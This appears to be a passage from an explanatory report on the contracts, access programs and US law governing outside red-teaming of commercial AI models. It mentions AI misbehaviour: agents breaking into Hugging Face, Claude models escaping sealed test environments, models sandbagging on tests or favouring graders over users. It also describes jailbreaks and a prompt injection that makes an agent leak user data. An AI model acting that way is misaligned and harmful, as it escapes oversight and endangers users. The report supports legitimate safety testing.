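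A small change to the project can reverse the answer under OpenAI's policy. Suppose the team uses the closed model's refusals to train an open-weight chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. The purpose is now defensive, but a general chatbot is an obvious alternative to ChatGPT, so the training ban probably applies. OpenAI's reason for the ban is that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards, which fits this case poorly because the team would be copying part of the safeguards.

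Sharing the data is also risky, because OpenAI's clause covers evaluation outputs that someone later uses or supplies for prohibited training. If the team gives its logs to a company building a rival chatbot, it has supplied training material. It is less clear whether the team would be responsible if it posted the logs publicly with a research paper and a stranger trained a chatbot on them. The team could reduce the risk by publishing only scores and a small sample of replies, but that would make the work harder to check.

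If the target were an open-weight model on the university's own machines, neither company's policy would apply. The team would only have to check the licences of the models it had downloaded.

### From the wording to what happens

In this case, a company can detect the attack much more easily than the training, because the requests pass through its servers while the attacker is trained on the university's computer. Unless the traffic reveals the training, the company might not hear of it until the team publishes a paper.

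Neither policy requires the company to act on a breach, but Anthropic can warn a customer or limit their access on suspicion alone. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that the words "warn" and "limit" were new in the November 2026 version. The policy now lists these milder options, although the earlier wording did not prevent Anthropic from sending a warning.

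OpenAI's Services Agreement lets the company suspend a customer who violates the agreement or its policies. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but can skip the notice where reasonably necessary. It also promises to cooperate in restoring access promptly once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem. Customers can appeal enforcement of the usage policies.

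For a university team, the most likely serious penalty is losing access, which can ruin a study that depends on one model. The contract also creates some financial risk. It normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but that protection does not cover a customer's breach of the restrictions, including the ban on bypassing safety mitigations. OpenAI may also keep the offending prompts and replies after the contract ends.

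It is hard to know how often companies warn or suspend people who test in good faith. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. More than 350 researchers and advocates later signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor, a commitment not to penalise good-faith testing. The letter is good evidence that researchers feared losing their accounts, but weaker evidence of how many had lost them.

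The mass suspensions that companies publicise are for suspected extraction, not testing. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning in July 2026. OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 accounts on July 24 and 25, and later linked more than 15,000 users to the campaign. It suspended or restricted accounts and tightened its registration controls. Because those figures count suspected extractors, they can't be used to estimate how many honest testers lose access.

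The Services Agreement may leave fewer suspensions on the public record. It forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship or the agreement without the other's written permission. A university might worry that this covers public complaints about a suspension. Whether OpenAI would use the clause that way is unknown, but a cautious university lawyer might advise silence anyway.

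### Why developers restrict testing

In its usage policies, OpenAI gives a reason for the training ban but none for the bans on testing. The best argument for the testing bans starts from the fact that no classifier can separate identical requests by their text. For example, two customers might each ask a chatbot to write the same fake bank email, one to count refusals for a paper and the other to steal passwords.

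Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that sophistication is also no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI has improved every stage of an attack. A provider therefore can't reliably tell a professional laboratory from a student by the technical quality of their work.

An exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would be easy to abuse, because a criminal could make the same claim. Fraudsters have already exploited Anthropic's educational accounts and security research programmes. A general right to test would also slow enforcement, because every suspended customer could claim to have been testing and the provider would have to investigate.

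These are good reasons to check who testers are before relaxing any safeguards, but weaker reasons to ban all testing that the company did not request. The ban deters honest testers more, because a university researcher who publishes under their own name has a lot to lose from a breach of contract, while a thief using a false name has little to fear. Klyman makes the related point that usage policies can discourage independent researchers from red-teaming models. Anthropic's rule, which forbids jailbreaking unless the company has authorised it, suits the problem better than OpenAI's two unqualified prohibitions. In practice the difference may be small, since OpenAI can grant exceptions and Anthropic can refuse authorisation.

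The training ban also protects OpenAI commercially from rivals who would copy its models cheaply, and the July campaign shows that this threat is real. According to Infobae, the October 2026 revision added an explicit ban on extracting "protected reasoning", OpenAI's term for what the July campaign targeted. A red-teamer who tries to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning, perhaps to learn why it complied with a request, may therefore break this rule as well as the general ones.

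### Licences for open-weight models

A tester who downloads a model may still face restrictions on its use. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's 2024 survey, 12 openly released the weights of their main models, and several of those put use restrictions in the licence. The restrictions varied widely. The Technology Innovation Institute's short list for Falcon 180B covered harm to minors, disinformation and harassment, while Stability AI had more than 45 prohibitions.

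Some of these rules could prohibit parts of a tester's work. In 2024, Meta and Mistral both prohibited weapons-related content. If a rule like that has no exception for research, a literal reading would forbid a researcher from getting a model to produce such content, even to show that its refusals fail. DeepSeek prohibited content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state, so a study of how its model answers political questions could also have broken its terms. Licences can also restrict training and hosting. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL banned model scraping, and Falcon's barred users from offering the model to others through an API. Developers often change licences between models, so a tester has to read the licence for the exact weights they downloaded.

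Terms are much harder to enforce on open weights than on an API, because the developer has no account to suspend. Responsible AI Licenses combine open access with a list of banned uses. In April 2024, Klyman wrote that nobody had tested whether developers could legally enforce these restrictions, and that few people would be paid to try. Closer enforcement might also require developers to monitor users, which would threaten users' privacy.

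Klyman points out that a restriction can still influence people who intend to obey it. University researchers are a good example, because they publish their methods and their employers care about licences. Some developers have left use restrictions out of research models because such restrictions could deter red-teaming. These developers often choose a standard licence such as Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions. A team that can choose its target or attacker model avoids most of these contract questions by picking one with such a licence.

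## Which approved programs exist, and what do they ask in return?

OpenAI and Anthropic run several programs for outside researchers. Between them, the programs offer free API credits, permission to attack a model's safeguards, models with looser safeguards, and access to systems inside the company. Researchers who get one of these rarely get the others with it. A researcher with free credits can still lose their account for jailbreaking. A security firm that OpenAI gives a less restricted model may use it to attack a client's network, but this access doesn't include permission to attack the model.

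### Free credits

Anthropic gives free API credits to people who study AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the usual award is $1,000, and it pays for the same models that any customer can buy. Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. They sometimes receive thousands of applications in a week and don't reply to people they turn down.

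Recipients of the award must still follow the usage policy. Anthropic acts when the rate of violations in an organisation's prompts passes a threshold, which puts red-teamers at a disadvantage. A business that sends 100,000 requests, 50 of them for prohibited help, has a violation rate of 0.05%. A researcher who opens an account to measure refusals and sends nothing but 500 prohibited requests has a rate of 100%, which is over the threshold wherever Anthropic has set it.

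Anthropic also lets researchers use retired models, but only in special cases. They request access through a separate form and pay the normal price. This could help someone repeat an old experiment on a closed model.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Researcher Access Program, which offers up to $1,000 of credits that work on any publicly available model and expire after a year. The *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits eligibility to people actively affiliated with a university or other research organisation, and to nonprofits that do research. Staff review applications every three months, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks for the credits. Someone who applies in early April waits for the June review and may not start until August.

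OpenAI reopened applications to the program in February 2025 and was still taking them in August 2026. The trade publication R&D World listed it among OpenAI's current offers when the company launched free ChatGPT access for academics in July.

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists misuse and new approaches to red teaming among the topics that OpenAI wants to fund. OpenAI tells grant holders that its usage policies still bind them, and that they can appeal if their research gets them suspended. It would therefore be risky for a researcher who wins credits for a red-teaming proposal to assume that the tests now count as solicited and are exempt from OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing."

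### Permission to attack

Anthropic directs jailbreak researchers to two other routes. A researcher who already collaborates closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. If it succeeds, Anthropic labels the account accordingly. The other route is the bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A student at a small university probably doesn't know anyone at Anthropic, so the bounty is their only realistic choice.

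Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that beats its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around its most capable models. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions, and the reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak qualifies.

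Participants test through a free model alias that runs the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's latest and most advanced public release. They may use it only for authorised red-teaming, so training an attacker model on the replies would need separate permission. The program's questions are all about biology, so it would be of little use to someone who studies fraud or phishing.

In return, participants sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal the jailbreaks they find, the test questions, how the classifiers work, or information about the models they tested. The ban also covers flaws that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely keep and publish everything a participant submits.

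Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak for biological weapons questions still works. The case for it is weaker after a fix, though the same jailbreak may work on another developer's model. But the agreement also prevents participants from publishing a failure rate that reveals nothing about the method. Unless Anthropic agrees to publication, a scientist whose career depends on papers gives up a lot for a chance at $35,000.

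OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. It pays for product flaws that an attacker could use to cause material harm and that OpenAI can fix in definite steps. One example is an instruction hidden in a web page that makes ChatGPT's agent, which acts on a user's behalf, leak that user's data. Researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims.

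Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. That threshold excludes flukes, but also some useful attacks. If a planted instruction works on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The bounty also covers replies that leak proprietary information about a model's reasoning, but OpenAI's usage policies ban extracting protected reasoning. A tester should ask OpenAI which rule applies before looking for such leaks.

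OpenAI occasionally runs private jailbreak campaigns, and researchers can apply when one opens. Past campaigns have covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's program has the advantage that accepted participants can submit a jailbreak at any time.

### Looser safeguards for vetted users

Ordinary safeguards hinder people whose jobs involve dangerous subjects. A security consultant needs working attacks to prove that a client's system is vulnerable, and a virologist asks questions that can trigger a classifier. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore vet some of these users and relax the safeguards for them.

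OpenAI's program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue supports a broad range of defensive work. Daybreak Red covers more specialised jobs, including penetration testing, in which an organisation pays experts to attack its own systems to find weak points.

OpenAI grants Blue to a specific person or service for a specific project, model and product, so approval may not carry over to a new project. Red requires separate approval, even for users with a verified identity or Blue access. Approved users don't automatically receive zero data retention, so OpenAI may keep a record of their prompts.

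Many organisations will use these models only indirectly, through a contractor. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* describes a partner program that OpenAI expanded on August 10, 2026. It names sixteen companies, including Accenture, KPMG and CrowdStrike, that can use the models to test their clients' systems. The clients receive the findings but not access to the models. Identity checks, logging and human oversight vary by engagement.

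OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is a narrower route for biologists. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Accepted institutions get more detailed answers on subjects that could serve both medicine and weapons. The models still block requests associated with weaponisation, and OpenAI still monitors use and applies its usage policies.

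Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program for the same two fields.

All these programs are for research that uses a model. Suppose a consultancy with Daybreak Red uses it to break into a bank's test network. The bank has permitted the attack on its network, and OpenAI has permitted that use of the model. If a consultant then tries to jailbreak the model to remove its remaining limits, they are attacking OpenAI's safeguards, which neither permission covers. Anthropic's verified users would likewise need to check that their approval expressly includes attacks on Claude.

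### Access inside the company

Some testers see models before the public does. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of its o3 model to the US and UK government institutes now called CAISI and AISI. CAISI tested the model's cyber and biological abilities, and AISI also tested its chemical abilities.

Government testers may still be unable to properly test the version of a model that is released. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that its own external red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to run proper tests on that final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

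OpenAI also hires private assessors, and published parts of their contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some assessors get models with fewer safeguards, or can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Reading it can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline the money, and says that payment never depends on the results.

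The assessors sign nondisclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts define the outputs of unreleased models, and anything the assessor discovers by using those models, as confidential. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, opened its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had received both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

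Pressure for deeper access grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Among stays whose length has been published, Apollo Research's is the longest. Apollo studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it.

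METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at tasks. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR proposed.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems a fair description.

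None of the four is assigned to test whether a member of the public could jailbreak a released model. OpenAI had asked for that kind of work in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it wanted assessors with partial inside knowledge to try jailbreaks and to test whether safeguards prevent help with cyber and biological attacks. The closest match in November is a plan for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring systems, but the two organizations have yet to agree on its scope.

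Anthropic has made a similar promise but chose a different evaluator. Its first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and have run a joint business group since then. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

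A developer can also suspend outside testing. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on July 23, 2026, after Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of real organisations. It later resumed them.

The table compares the terms of the main programs.

| Program | Who can take part | Access | Payment | Confidentiality and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
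| Anthropic researcher credits | Safety and alignment researchers in supported countries | Standard models; usage policy applies | Normally $1,000 in credits | Ordinary customer terms |
| OpenAI researcher credits | Affiliated researchers and research nonprofits in supported countries | Public models; usage policies apply | Up to $1,000 in credits | OpenAI's sharing and publication policy |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Free alias for authorised jailbreaking | Up to $35,000 per universal jailbreak | Nondisclosure agreement, even for fixed flaws |
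| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Product flaws; jailbreaks excluded | Rewards for qualifying reports | Reports go to OpenAI through the platform Bugcrowd |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted security users | Cyber models, in two tiers | None; users are customers | No automatic zero data retention |
| OpenAI life science access | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on sensitive biology | None; users are customers | OpenAI monitors use |
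| OpenAI pre-release assessments, 2025 terms | Assessors OpenAI engages | Early models, some with fewer safeguards | Offered to all assessors | Nondisclosure agreement; OpenAI approves publications |
| Transluce pilot at OpenAI | Transluce staff OpenAI approves | Six weeks on site with selected models and tests | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
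| Accenture at Anthropic | Accenture, Anthropic's choice | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | Anthropic pays directly | Reporting standards still unsettled |

### The developer as chooser of its own examiners

The main objection to the November agreements is that OpenAI has too much control over the people who are supposed to check it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases the company approves each member of the visiting team and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements confirm much of this.)

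Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes two critics. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

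OpenAI replies that it is giving the assessors some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

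Deep access requires vetting and confidentiality. Someone who can use an unreleased model and read its training data could leak valuable secrets or information that helps attackers. OpenAI has good reason to screen visitors for security risks and to remove such details from a report before publication.

The same argument is a much weaker justification for controlling conversations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo's terms both let OpenAI request redactions, so it already has a way to keep secrets that employees mention from becoming public. A list of approved employees adds little protection and could easily keep assessors away from the people with the most awkward information to share.

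Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitoring system was off for a week. Under Apollo's rules, the team can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the team has no independent evidence, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it must leave out the claim about the monitor. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also lets the company block true claims about events that left no record.

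Transluce accepted a restriction that may matter more. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. A developer has commercial reasons to keep unreleased models secret, but the public would then learn nothing from Transluce about a dangerous fault in one. The Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do damage outside the company before release. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will read them.

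OpenAI could also keep the security checks but stop choosing its own examiners. A government could clear assessors to work at any developer, much as it clears contractors for defence work. This would take time to set up, and a government might have its own reasons to favour a national champion, but the developer would no longer choose who assesses it.

The effect of OpenAI's control depends on what an assessor reports. If a report describes a serious fault after OpenAI has reviewed it, the finding is quite believable, because the company had a strong incentive to dispute it. Approved assessors do publish unwelcome findings. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what users or the company's leaders want. A report that finds no serious fault is weaker evidence, since the fault may lie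 in a model or a conversation that the assessor wasn't allowed to examine.

Time limits have a similar effect. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. In October, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. Transluce says its own access falls short of an employee's.

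The best protection in the new agreements is the assessors' right to publish the limits they worked under. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, which begin in early December. It has promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

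## What does the law permit, and who protects good-faith testers?

A tester who jailbreaks a chatbot without permission usually breaks a contract, and the company can close the account or sue for its losses. If the tester also commits a crime, the state can prosecute and a court can impose a prison sentence. Most of the criminal laws that might apply to jailbreaking are older than chatbots. Legislators wrote them for people who break into computers or unlock protected films, and they fit a person typing questions into a chat window rather badly.

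### Breaking the terms and breaking in

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also lets victims sue, usually only if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warn that an AI developer could sue a researcher under the CFAA for accessing its model in a way it did not intend, though they say the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated.

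Two court decisions have made it much less likely that breaking a website's terms of service would count as exceeding authorised access under the CFAA. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating profiles of fictitious job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal district court in Washington concluded that breaking such terms would not in itself violate the CFAA. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court moved in a similar direction a year later.

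Van Buren v. United States (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had access to the database, but only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he had access to that part of the computer and his motive for using it was irrelevant.

In the bookshop example, a customer who logs in and coaxes the chatbot into naming the murderer has broken the shop's terms, but has not entered any part of the computer that was closed to customers. The customer would enter a closed part by guessing an employee's password and opening the file containing the chatbot's instructions.

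In Van Buren, the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put information off limits or whether a contract can too. A company could therefore still argue that its terms put certain information entirely off limits. That argument would be strongest against a tester who extracts text the company deliberately hides, such as the chatbot's instructions or private reasoning, and weaker against one who gets the model to write something new.

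Testers who open a new account after a personal ban take a greater legal risk than those who only break a clause in the terms of use. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking terms of use is not enough for liability under the CFAA, but that Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it continued after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. The decision predates Van Buren, and nobody can be sure how a court would apply it to a chatbot.

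Companies sometimes describe prompting as hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI alleged that the New York Times's research into its model was hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's copyright suit, so the allegation is weak evidence that the company would sue a university over a jailbreak paper, but a university's lawyers would notice it.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, provided the researcher designs the work to avoid harm and uses the results primarily to promote security or safety. The department also said that breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, does not by itself justify federal charges.

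This policy only describes how the department intends to use its discretion. A later administration can withdraw it, state prosecutors need not follow it, and companies can still sue.

### When a bad answer is not a security flaw

Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 200 pairs of job applications, identical except for the applicants' names, and finds that it recommends men more often. The chatbot's recommendations are unfair, but nobody has gained access to anything. The Justice Department's definition requires a "security flaw or vulnerability", and it would be a stretch to call this bias one. The definition mentions safety only when it describes what the researcher does with the results.

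Harmful answers are harder to classify. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, one could say either that a safeguard has failed, as in a conventional security flaw, or that the model has only given an answer it shouldn't have. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations. She says the department's wording has reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI systems.

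Prosecution for a bias test is probably unlikely, since Sandvig itself concerned a discrimination test. The narrow definition does more harm in company policies. Longpre and colleagues found that developers' existing promises not to sue mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and left out jailbreaks, hate speech and misinformation. They themselves define good-faith research more broadly, to include attempts to produce any unwanted behaviour that the usage policy normally disallows.

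Some tests are illegal even when the tester acts in good faith. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some jurisdictions, particularly with systems that generate images or video. They recommend that governments issue guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, protect them, because companies cannot waive criminal law.

### Copyright law and the locks around a model

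Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, prohibits circumventing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Software can be a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that a developer might claim that jailbreaking its chatbot circumvents such a lock by bypassing the chatbot's filters. The law allows civil suits, and wilful violations for commercial gain can be crimes.

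Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Security research already has an exemption, and in the 2024 round a petitioner named Weiss requested another for research into bias in generative AI models. Supporters asked to widen the proposed exemption to "trustworthiness" research, which would have included tests for harmful answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also backed an exemption.

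In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, recommended refusing the proposed exemption for this research. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright, but concluded that the obstacle was companies' control over their own servers, not section 1201. Companies could still shut researchers out if the exemption were granted. The Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, as the Office announced in *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

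Her reasoning depends on two definitions. A technical measure "effectively controls access" to a work if a user normally has to supply some information, or apply some process, to gain access. Circumventing a measure means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without the copyright owner's authority. Supporters of the exemption had named three such measures: account logins, limits on request rates, and the safeguards that block harmful answers.

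A login clearly controls access, and hacking one could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described using valid credentials in ways that the terms prohibited, and most district courts have held that such use is not circumvention. The Register applied the same reasoning to people who open new accounts after a ban, but added in a footnote that she was not approving of the practice.

A rate limit requires users to refrain from sending requests too often, so it doesn't require them to supply information as a password does. A program that waits longer between requests after each error complies with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write one.

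The safeguards the Register considered were external filters, hidden instructions added to the user's prompt, and training that teaches the model to refuse. None requires the user to enter anything like a key, and an almost infinite variety of ordinary prompts gets through. She also found no evidence that the system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other prompt. A jailbreak may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but it does not disable the safeguard. She reached a similar view of fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals, partly because harmless fine-tuning can have the same effect by accident.

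The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this but disagreed about jailbreaks that make a model reveal its hidden instructions. In NTIA's view, extracting that text does circumvent a technical measure, because the developer has trained the model not to disclose it. Jailbreaks that extract hidden text therefore carry the greatest legal risk under both the CFAA and section 1201.

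NTIA also suggested that the existing security exemption might cover some of this work, since a biased or infringing output could itself be a security flaw. The Register declined to read the exemption that way. Nobody had formally asked to expand it, the evidence concerned a different use, and it requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation, which jailbreakers of a hosted chatbot usually lack.

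The two sides also disagreed about evidence. In August 2024, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, argued jointly with academic researchers that the number of signatures on the open letter for a safe harbor showed a high likelihood of a chilling effect. The Register wanted at least one concrete example of research that section 1201 had stopped. One study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests because failed jailbreaks led to suspensions, but it did not mention fear of copyright law. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen during a study of its image generator, and he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too, but there was no sign that it had threatened a section 1201 claim.

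The Register's standard was demanding, because it is hard to produce evidence of research that nobody started. But she was probably right on the main point. The researchers' own examples are about losing accounts, and Longpre and colleagues had written that legal protection would not prevent suspensions.

The Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption helped testers in one way, because the Office said that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed that reasoning. The Register worried that an exemption would imply that anyone it did not cover was breaking the law. A court might still disagree with her, and she described parts of the record as thin.

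The next round is under way. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that GitHub, the code-hosting company, asked developers in April which section 1201 issues to prioritise. Petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* explains that the Office has grouped the proposals into ten classes, listed in its October 28 notice. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, and opponents by February 22, 2027. If none of the classes covers AI research, supporters of an exemption for it will probably have to wait for the following round, whose exemptions would begin in October 2030.

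The security research exemption seems likely to remain in force until then, because the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew opposition.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

Because the law leaves these gaps, Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed in March 2024 that AI companies voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account bans.

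Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would waive the terms of service that prohibit the research, make no claim under section 1201, and treat the work as "authorized" under the CFAA. A company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, but its authorization could also help the researcher in a criminal case, because it is hard to convict someone of unauthorized access when the computer's owner authorized it in advance.

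Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would review research proposals independently and promptly, offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, and reinstate anyone it had penalised for good-faith work. It would also promise not to limit research just because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the company had put in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They could not disrupt the service or look for other people's data. If they found such data by accident, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

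The proposal rests on a review of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, and some developers already had safe harbors for security research. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, which makes the protection much weaker for a researcher whose findings embarrass them. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

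They also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at four of the seven companies, with the most at Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check the cases. They admit their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who were too worried to begin.

### What developers have promised since

Before the proposal was public, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. OpenAI now bans unsolicited safety testing, which makes it harder to know what the 2024 extension covers. A tester should therefore ask OpenAI in writing before relying on it.

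Klyman and colleagues wrote in June 2024 that several other companies had said they would not change their practices until the government forced them to. The researchers blamed cautious legal teams, which have little reason to give up a right to sue when no law requires it.

Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, testing counts as good faith only if its "sole purpose" is to identify a reportable vulnerability. Researchers may do only what is needed to prove the flaw exists, and must not disclose it to anyone else without "notice" from Anthropic. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. These terms suit a researcher who has found a way into another customer's account better than one who wants to measure refusals across 2,000 prompts.

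On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. A customer that adopts it promises to recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim over the authorised work. The standard includes attempts to bypass safeguards and tests for unintended outputs, so it covers much of the research that older security promises omit.

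A company has to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas the older one for traditional security research is on by default for new programs. Once an administrator selects the AI version, the company's HackerOne page displays a badge, so testers can check for the protection before they start. Under HackerOne's guidelines, the company can't decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

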